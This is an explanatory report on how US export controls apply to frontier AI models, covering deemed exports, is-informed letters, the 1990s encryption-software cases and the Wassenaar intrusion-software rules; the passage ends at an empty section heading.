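# Restricting access to frontier AI models by nationality and country

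## How export controls work, and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that require government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or people. Governments have long applied them to machine tools, chips and encryption. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied them to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred every foreign national from both unless the department granted a license. Both were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), their developer, the US company Anthropic, announced that it could not block only foreign users at short notice. It switched the models off for everybody. The department relied on export law, so its authority to restrict who uses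 a model depends first on what that law treats as an export.

### The statute, the regulations and the control list

Several US agencies control exports. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department cover nuclear equipment and know-how. The Commerce Department handles most other controlled exports, mainly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

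BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. The EAR also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content, usually more than 25 percent by value, and some goods that foreign plants make with American technology. BIS's *Part 772* defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. The definition does not include services, which matters a good deal for AI.

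The regulations reach widely, but under BIS's *Part 736*, anyone may go ahead with a transaction without a license unless the regulations require one. To find out whether they do, an exporter usually starts with the Commerce Control List.

BIS adds an item to the list by amending the regulations, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read one. The first digit is one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter after it is the type of item: A for equipment, B for test and production gear, C for materials, D for software, E for technology. The last three digits indicate why the government controls the item, with 000 to 099 for national security, 100 to 199 for missile technology, and so on up to 990 to 999 for anti-terrorism. In January 2025 BIS created the number 4E091 for the weights of certain AI models,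 which classifies them as computer technology controlled for national security.

Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS to classify a product when they are unsure. Anything subject to the EAR that fits no entry is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 goods can go to most countries without a license. BIS also has a temporary series, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. ECRA separately lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

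Once an exporter has a classification number, it checks the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. An X in a cell means that the exporter needs a license. BIS gives the hypothetical example of a $10,000 item classified as 2A000.a and bound for Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but none in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a license. The exporter must then apply for a license or find a license exception, which is a standing permission for a defined class of shipments. The exception for low-value goods stops at $5,000 for this entry, so it doesn't cover this shipment, though another exception might.

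### Users, uses and later movements

Item and destination settle most cases, but a license requirement can also arise from who will use the item, what they will use it for, or what the exporter does to support a forbidden project. These rules can apply even to an EAR99 item that would otherwise need no license. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. It also restricts certain uses. Section 744.22, for example, covers any item that the exporter knows is intended for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding finding out.

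The controls also follow the item after it leaves. BIS distinguishes three movements:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. (It has a second meaning, for knowledge that changes hands inside the country, which comes up below.)
- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

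The later movements mattered in a recent case involving Applied Materials, a California maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. It had been selling machines called ion implanters to a customer that the government placed on the Entity List in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, it shipped more of them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China, without a license. The shipments to China needed a license even though they went through Korea. According to BIS (2026), the machines were worth about $126 million, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million.

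That sum was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. BIS's *Penalties* page lists the ordinary civil maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which makes it illegal for other businesses to take part in an export with it. Supply Chain Dive reports that the largest penalty so far is the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

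A company that needs a license applies to BIS. The application describes the item and names the parties, and some goods require more information. Applications for advanced AI chips, for example, must include purchase orders. Other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, take part in the decision, and a committee of assistant secretaries with a Commerce chair can decide cases by majority vote. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends an intent-to-deny letter with its reason, and the applicant has 45 days to persuade BIS otherwise. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence provision with a presumption of denial.

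### When showing something counts as exporting it

A foreign engineer who studies a design in Texas can take that knowledge home. US law therefore regulates the "release" of controlled technology or source code, which means revealing it to a foreign person by letting them inspect something or by telling them about it in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is called a *deemed export*, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country.

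Each term in that definition has limits. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. BIS's list of the forms this information can take includes "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so its drafters can hardly have been thinking of large AI systems. "Source code" is a program as its author wrote it. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version that a machine runs, but sending object code abroad is still an export. The inspection must also reveal technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release.

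A company that sends or stores unclassified technology abroad is not exporting it if strong end-to-end encryption protects the file and the company does not deliberately store it in one of a group of restricted countries. But anyone who gives out a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release controlled technology, needs the same permission as for the technology itself.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. People on work visas are still foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country.

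Ordinary deemed-export law still usually distinguishes among foreign persons by country. A release to a Canadian counts as an export to Canada, and it needs a license only if shipping the same technology to Canada would need one. If someone has held several nationalities, BIS uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guidance for researchers, notes that the State Department's stricter rules for weapons count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

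### Published information

Information that is already public mostly falls outside the system. BIS treats unclassified technology and software as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting it on an open website counts, as does placing it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants one. Results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers are free to publish them. Files that a machine can use to make firearm parts, and some encryption software, can remain controlled even when published.

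How the exclusion applies to AI depends on how a model is released to the public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and if the developer doesn't restrict redistribution, the weights seem to fit BIS's description of published software or technology well. A model that anyone can use through a website is harder to classify, because the public can buy the service but the developer has not published the model itself. Harvard Law Review regards the exclusion as a plausible defense for Anthropic, but whether it would succeed is contested.

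### The is-informed letter

BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company without amending the control list, which takes time and gives everyone notice. Several sections of the EAR allow it to inform the company, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that certain exports now need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a forbidden user or use. The letter binds the company at once, and BIS does not publish it.

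The best-known examples are public largely because the companies that received the notices disclosed them to shareholders. On August 26, 2022, the government told the chip designer NVIDIA that it now needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips, the leading processors for AI, to China or Russia. The requirement was "effective immediately", according to the company's securities filing, which WorldECR quotes in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). NVIDIA warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its competitor AMD also reported restrictions, according to Fortune (2022).

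The same thing happened in April 2025 with the H20, another NVIDIA AI chip. This time the requirement covered exports to China and a wider group of countries, as well as sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries, wherever the buyer was located. According to the filing by NVIDIA (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA reported the following month that it had written off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

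When the first of these letters arrived, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) described the instrument as one that BIS rarely used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that BIS has since used it fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often ahead of public rules. Each of the chip letters covered hardware that a company ships and was aimed at particular countries. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied the same instrument to two AI models and to foreign persons of every nationality, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

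### Three ways of having a model

Having an AI model, unlike having a chip, can mean at least three different things. The definitions above fit some of them better than others.

The fullest form of access is having the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests). The developer cannot take the copy back. Sending weights to a computer abroad is the closest of the three forms of access to a classic export, because a copy leaves the country and the recipient controls it.

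BIS put the entry for model weights, 4E091, in group E (technology) rather than group D (software). This matters inside the United States because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. If weights were more like object code, an American engineer could give them to a foreign colleague in San Francisco without exporting anything, though emailing them to London would still be an export. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and that looks like the better reading. The entry's legal status is uncertain, however, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that created it, yet the regulations still contained references to 4E091 in August 2026.

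A second way is to work on the model as an employee of its developer. An employee may see training code, design documents, experimental results and sometimes the weights. The deemed-export rule exists for this situation, and an AI laboratory with foreign staff is in much the same position as a chip designer with foreign staff.

Most people use models only in the third way, through hosted access. They send a prompt to a model running on the provider's servers and get an answer back, without ever seeing the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 letter nonetheless treated hosted access as a release, and whether the law allows that is contested.

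This example places each of three people in all three positions. The first is a Canadian engineer who lives in California on a work visa. The second was born in China and now lives in the United States as a permanent resident. The third is a Canadian citizen in Toronto, a customer whom the developer might also hire to work from home there. In this example, the weights count as technology and have not been published.

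| | Receives the weights | Works on the model as an employee | Uses the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in California on a work visa | Deemed export to Canada | Deemed export to Canada | Contested |
| Permanent resident born in China, in the US | Not an export | Not an export | Not an export |
| Customer in Toronto | Export to Canada | Export to Canada | Contested |

The engineer is a foreign person because her visa does not make her a permanent resident. If she had been born in Iran and had later become a Canadian citizen, BIS would still go by her Canadian citizenship. The permanent resident is not a foreign person because he has a green card. Inside the United States, his employer can show him everything it shows a citizen, wherever he was born and even if he has kept a Chinese passport. If he flew to Shanghai with the weights on a laptop, however, he would be making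 an ordinary export to China. Weights or training code that the developer sends to Toronto are also exports because they leave the United States, even if the person who opens the file there is an American.

An "export" in the table may still be allowed without a license. For each of the four firm entries for Canada, the developer has to go through the earlier questions about classification, destination, user and use, and may well find that nobody needs a license. An is-informed letter that covers all foreign persons would settle the matter, and the developer would need a license for both Canadians but not for the man born in China. An employer can tell the engineer from the permanent resident from their hiring papers. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows an email address and a payment card, and neither shows whether a user in California has a visa or a green card.

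## Encryption software: export licenses for code, 1991–2000

In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption software away from foreigners while leaving Americans free to use it. People were already sharing programs on the internet, and they could rarely tell who was downloading what they posted.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government cared who had it because American intelligence agencies read foreign communications. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), wrote that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the United States, and mentioned foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers. The State Department therefore listed encryption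 as a munition, alongside tanks and body armor, and required exporters to get a license.

### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to two friends to upload. One put it on Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists worldwide could reach. The other posted it to a newsgroup on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The tag was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where Usenet sent the posting. Volunteers around the world soon began helping to improve the program, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992 in about ten languages.

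US Customs agents called Zimmermann in February 1993, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. A grand jury in San Jose took up the case, prosecutors subpoenaed his email records, and he could communicate with his former collaborators overseas only through their lawyers. He has since said that he was "quite guilty", because he had worked on version 2 of PGP with programmers in other countries. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) admits that he had also wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but he couldn't say so during the investigation without helping the prosecutor prove intent.

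The US Attorney closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also guessed that the government might not have wanted to risk a ruling either that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. The prosecutor in charge cautioned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to newspaper reports cited by McCullagh (1996) in *Zimmermann case is dropped*. The investigation therefore left the law unchanged, but it made PGP better known.

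### The 40-bit limit

American companies could sell weak encryption abroad more easily than strong encryption. In the export version of Netscape's web browser, the secret part of the key was 40 bits long. Anyone with enough computers can try all 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number to try.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, published a recording of one such "secure" session and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try the possible keys. He found the right one in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of them, but someone else had already found it. Netscape estimated that breaking a session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time, but a student, Andrew Twyman, then did it for $584.

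The same search against a key with 128 secret bits would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long, so weakening a product for export made it far less secure. A thief could run the same search as an intelligence agency to steal from the product's users, and at least one bank, Wells Fargo, had just begun to let customers manage their accounts through Netscape's browser.

### The move to the Commerce Department

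In December 1996 President Clinton transferred export control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. Encryption software was no longer classed as a munition and received an ordinary classification number, 5D002. But the regulations still generally required a license for every destination except Canada, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

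The new rules also had a special definition of "export" for encryption software, which included publishing the software online unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. The Ninth Circuit read the definition to cover access by anyone outside the United States and by foreign nationals inside it. The exclusion for published information, which covers most other software, protected encryption code only if it was printed on paper. The same code on a disk or website needed a license.

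That left an obvious way around the controls, and some activists used it in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how they bought the source code of PGP version 5, published in the United States as 12 printed volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that the code was on a University of Oslo website by mid-August, about two months after the books appeared. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered the program itself on a page that tried to block foreign downloads, but a copy turned up on a server in the Netherlands before the scanning was finished.

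### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn, an American engineer, had already sued over the government's different treatment of code on paper and code on disk. In early 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several ciphers. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

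In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn on every point. The arms-export statute barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, so the judge would not consider whether Karn's disk belonged there. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, then applied the test for rules that restrict speech only as a side effect of pursuing another aim. Such a rule is valid if it serves an important government interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The judge found that the government was concerned with what the disk would help foreigners do and was not trying to suppress the ideas on it.

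Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, because the same ciphers were widely available abroad or were weak enough to be broken by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The judge replied that this was a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess. He added that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. Karn had conceded that using the book's code took more time and effort than using the disk, and the judge thought this was reason enough to treat the two differently.

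Karn appealed, and the appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because the rules had just changed, according to *The Applied Cryptography Case*, his website about the lawsuit. After the rules changed again in January 2000, he let the case end as moot, with nothing left for a court to decide. Karn (2000) admitted that this was less satisfying than winning in court, but said he had got everything he wanted for practical purposes.

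Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, did better in court for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a license for both, and for a set of instructions he had written in plain English. He sued in February 1995. In April 1996, a few weeks after Karn's defeat, a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech. She struck down the State Department's rules in December 1996 and the Commerce Department's in August 1997.

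In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely enough for others to test. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a machine. The panel noted that a computer can't use source code until someone has translated it, and in any case rejected the idea that code loses First Amendment protection because it has a practical function.

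Because the code was speech, requiring a license to publish it was a *prior restraint*. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for them. The restraint must be brief and last for a fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. Officials could refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. Applicants who lost could not seek court review.

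The panel's opinion lasted less than five months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, and the court granted it and withdrew the opinion. The rules changed before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein continued the suit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome for researchers. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said the government would not enforce several parts of them. In July 2003 the judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing because he faced no concrete threat he could sue over. Bernstein (2003) noted in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* that he could return to court if such a threat arose.

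Peter Junger's case concerned a course on computers and the law that he taught at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Junger, a law professor, wanted to post some encryption programs he had written on the course website. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department whether five of them needed an export license, and it found that four did. It also cleared the first chapter of his textbook for export in print, but said that an electronic version would need a license if it contained controlled code.

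Junger also worried that he might not be allowed to accept foreign students into his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The fear was reasonable, since a professor who took the deemed-export rule literally would have had to ask about his students' citizenship before showing them a program. But the appeal was about the website, and the judges did not rule on classroom teaching.

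Junger lost in the trial court, which thought that source code's practical function outweighed its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The export rules had changed since the trial court's ruling, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new ones. Junger then settled. In a note reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he explained that he did not want to risk the appeal victory, although he still thought the new rules were constitutionally questionable.

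### What "code is speech" settled

People often cite these cases together to argue that code is speech. Two appeals rulings accepted that argument, but only the one in Junger's case survived. Under that ruling, the government can no longer answer a challenge in the Sixth Circuit by saying that source code is merely a machine part. But the court also said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, provided the government shows that the harm it fears is real and that the control will in fact reduce it. The judges lacked the evidence to decide whether the encryption rules passed that test, and Junger settled before any court did.

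Both appeals courts also reasoned more narrowly than the slogan suggests, relying on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads an AI model's weights that way, so a developer who wanted to publish weights would probably need a different argument. A customer of a hosted model would presumably have to base any free-speech claim on the prompts and answers.

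Bernstein's procedural argument might apply more easily to restrictions on AI models. It challenged the licensing officials' unlimited discretion, and the Supreme Court cases it relied on are still good law even though the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion. But the argument applies only where the thing that needs a license is a form of expression.

### 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group, brought the same dispute back to court. In 2012 it posted files for 3D-printing working plastic guns or gun parts. In May 2013 the State Department warned the group that it might have exported controlled technical data without permission. The group took the files down and later sued. The trial court refused to block the controls while the case was pending, and an appeals court upheld that refusal. In June 2018 the government settled, and a month later it approved the files for release. *Defense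 Distributed et al v United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) recounts this history.

The dispute continued in a second lawsuit, in which Defense Distributed sued the State Department. Rules issued in January 2020 moved authority over most gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, though litigation in another court delayed the change until May 2021. In March 2023, the court hearing Defense Distributed's suit dismissed the request for an order against the State Department as moot because the department no longer regulated the files. The court did not rule on whether the government may require a license to publish a gun file.

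Karn's case became moot because he could export his disk, whereas the gun-file case became moot when control of the files passed to another department. In all four cases, the government changed the rules, promised not to enforce them or settled before there was a final appeal ruling on whether it can license the publication of code. A company that wants such a ruling may find it hard to get, because the government can usually change the rule first.

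### Why the government relaxed the controls

New rules that took effect on January 14, 2000 effectively allowed the free export of publicly available encryption source code, including the code on Karn's disk. The general license requirement remained, with wider exceptions, and Bernstein's side complained that researchers still had to send their software to the government before showing it to foreigners.

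The evidence on the government's motives is mostly circumstantial, but several pressures favored relaxing the controls. One was *foreign availability*. If foreign buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere, a control takes business from domestic sellers while denying buyers little. By the late 1990s, the code on Karn's disk had been on foreign websites for years. In Karn's case, government lawyers argued that a ready-made product anyone could ship anywhere was a much greater threat than source code on the internet. This argument had some merit, since many people who could download source code would not have known how to turn it into a reliable product. But it weakened as finished products became easier to find abroad.

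The controls also hurt American companies and may have pushed some encryption work overseas. C2Net Software, a US company, set up an offshore development team to keep its encryption outside the rules. Most of its competitors instead sold weakened products to foreign customers, according to a C2Net account quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008). Exporting an American programmer's code could require a license when a foreign competitor's identical product did not, which gave companies a reason to hire foreign programmers.

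The lawsuits may also have influenced both changes. The 1996 transfer came just before the California judge struck down the State Department's rules, and the January 2000 rules came while Bernstein's rehearing was pending. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused either change, but their influence would explain why the 2000 rules were especially generous to published source code, which was the subject of all three lawsuits and the issue on which the government's legal position was weakest.

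Finally, the government's security argument had become harder to make, because businesses and banks were moving onto the internet and needed encryption that criminals could not break. Relaxing the controls would still impede intelligence gathering, since some foreign targets would use strong encryption to hide their messages. The availability of encryption abroad and lost business seem to me the most persuasive reasons for accepting this, because the controls were hurting Americans while doing less and less to keep strong encryption from foreign targets.

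### Copied files and hosted models

Controls on AI models will not necessarily fail in the same way, but for model weights the comparison is close. PGP was a file, and once one copy was abroad, people could make as many more as they liked. A control on a file has to work from the first day, because a later order to the author achieves nothing. People could also learn from the source code how to write such programs. A retired NSA official told Zimmermann in 2004 that this had particularly worried the agency when PGP first appeared.

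Hosted access differs from downloaded software because the provider can later cut off a customer. A foreigner who gets past a nationality check on a hosted model therefore gains less than one who downloaded PGP. The provider can even withdraw a model worldwide, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed, which Zimmermann could not have done with PGP.

Foreign availability matters in both cases. Cutting off foreigners' access to an American model denies them little if they can get a comparable one elsewhere, although substitutes may take longer to appear because building a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than writing an encryption program. The 40-bit limit also shows that a control meant to deny a capability to adversaries can deny protection to ordinary users. Similarly, an AI model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them. A provider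 that cuts off a customer also can't take back the answers the model has already given. If those include working attack code, the customer can copy it as easily as PGP.

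## Hacking tools: the "intrusion software" controls, 2013–2022

Governments tried to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive states long before AI models could write attack code. The controls they agreed on in 2013 also covered much of security researchers' everyday work, and the United States took more than eight years to turn the controls into a working rule.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

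The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It had 41 members in 2015, including the United States and Russia. The members have kept common control lists since 1996 and revise them by consensus at a meeting each December. Each member then writes the changes into its own law and issues its own licenses, so an entry can be broader in one country than in another. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) says that adopting the changes lets American companies compete on equal terms with companies in other member states.

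In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance product: equipment that can search the traffic of a whole city or country for named people, and tools built around "intrusion software". Such software is popularly known as spyware or "state trojans", according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. Gadgets Tech Gadgets' *Google says controversial export proposal would make the world 'less secure'* (2017) reports that many of the provisions were aimed at companies that bought software flaws, packaged them as spyware and sold it to repressive governments in countries like Ethiopia and Bahrain. Governments have used such products to watch dissidents, journalists and minorities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule*.

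### What the 2013 text controlled

Under the agreed definition, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that instructions from outside can run. Many *exploits*, pieces of code that use a flaw to break into a system, fit this definition.

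The members controlled the technology required to develop intrusion software, and the systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. They did not control intrusion software itself. For example, the controls covered the system a police agency used to put spyware on a journalist's phone and send it commands, but not the spyware on the phone. Carrying an infected phone across a border therefore did not make someone an exporter.

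However, defenders use much the same tools. Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points before an attacker does, and their software often delivers and controls exploits. BIS acknowledged in 2015 that the new entries covered penetration-testing products.

The technology entry reached further into research. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to work out how an attacker could exploit it, and a good explanation of that is also a guide to writing the exploit. BIS wrote that the entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". The controls excluded published information, but researchers usually keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, so their findings could need a license while they were still trying to get it fixed.

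### The proposal of May 2015

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed to put the 2013 entries into US law. Exporters would need a license for every destination except Canada, and almost no license exceptions would apply. BIS would look favorably on applications to export to most foreign offices of US companies, to contractual business partners in a group of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would decide other applications case by case.

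There was also a presumption of denial for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has no fix for yet, often because it doesn't know about it. Much vulnerability research deals with zero-days, since researchers look for flaws that nobody has found.

BIS expected to soften the restrictions by issuing broad licenses, but it admitted it did not know what the rule's impact would be. It consulted the public, though the law did not require it to, and asked companies whether the rule would hamper legitimate research or their ability to protect their networks.

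BIS received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in bug trackers, by instant message and sometimes in person. BIS had said the controls would not cover information about a vulnerability and its causes. Google thought they sometimes would, and argued that nobody should ever need a license to report a bug so that it can be fixed.

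BIS caused some of the problem itself. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the United Kingdom had adopted the same Wassenaar entries without trying to control exploits or vulnerability reports, whereas the American proposal, read plainly, seemed to cover exploits themselves. Privacy International also found that the proposal lacked clear protections for research.

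Many commenters objected to the Wassenaar entries themselves, so BIS could have fixed only part of the problem by redrafting its own rule. BIS later summarized the comments in the Federal Register (2022) as saying that the entries were too broad and described the wrong items, that the licensing burden on legitimate work was heavy, and that the technology control could cripple research. EFF (2015) urged BIS to revise the proposal and to take the problem back to the other Wassenaar members. BIS never put the proposal into force, and the US government reopened the negotiations in 2016.

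### The exemptions of December 2017

The members published three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes the malicious tools more closely. They exempted software that only delivers basic updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator. They also exempted technology exchanged for *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*.

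Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or analyzing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) gives examples of who these people might be, including system administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and the organizers of bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

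Both exemptions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange. Two researchers who swap exploit-building techniques out of general interest do not qualify, because neither is responsible for fixing anything. Some commenters later asked BIS to widen the definitions to cover such routine sharing. BIS refused, saying that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products with flaws, was not controlled.

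### The US rule and its exception

In October 2021, BIS published its new rule in *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and BIS made it final with small changes that May. BIS received 12 comments this time. The Commerce Department wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", as quoted in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

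The rule put the amended Wassenaar entries on the control list and added a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports of these items without a license. The exception was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. It leaves out four kinds of export:

- Exports to embargoed countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.
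- Exports to government users of any country in Country Group D, which contains countries that raise security or weapons-proliferation concerns or are under a US arms embargo. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are in the group too, but their national incident response teams can still receive these items to deal with attacks and flaws.
- Exports to private users located in the part of Group D that raises national-security concerns, including China and Russia, or in the part under an arms embargo. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive the intrusion-software items, as can anyone who qualifies under the two 2017 exemptions.
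- Exports to anyone, anywhere, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use the item on a system without its owner's authorization.

Nationality alone matters less under these controls than location and employer. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in Seattle can see controlled exploit research without a license, because the restriction on private users does not apply to deemed exports. Her employer would generally need a license to send the same research to a private company in Shanghai for any purpose other than fixing a flaw or responding to an attack. It would also need a license to show the engineer the research if she were acting for the Chinese government. Only nationals of the embargoed countries lose the license exception because of their nationality.

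"Government user" is a broad category that includes state research institutes, utilities in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares, and individuals acting for a government. One company complained that having to check researchers' government ties before talking to them would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to make these checks, but kept the restriction because removing it could give Group D governments access through intermediaries.

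BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 additional license applications a year, far fewer than Google had feared for itself alone in 2015, and that the paperwork would take 84 hours and cost $2,520 annually. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, with some reason, since the figure covers only the time companies spend filing applications, not the time they spend working out whether they need to file. Still, if the number of applications is even roughly right, the exception removed most of the burden people had objected to.

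In the final version, BIS also copied ACE's ban on known unauthorized use into the license exception for encryption (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*). Otherwise, an exporter could have escaped the ban by adding encryption to a hacking tool, because a tool with built-in encryption can fall under the older encryption entries, which have their own exception.

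There is less evidence on whether such controls keep spyware from repressive governments. In 2015, leaked internal documents from Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, suggested that many spyware vendors had learned to work within export controls. According to Gadgets Tech Gadgets, these vendors got licenses when they could and otherwise did business in secret.

### One flaw, two recipients

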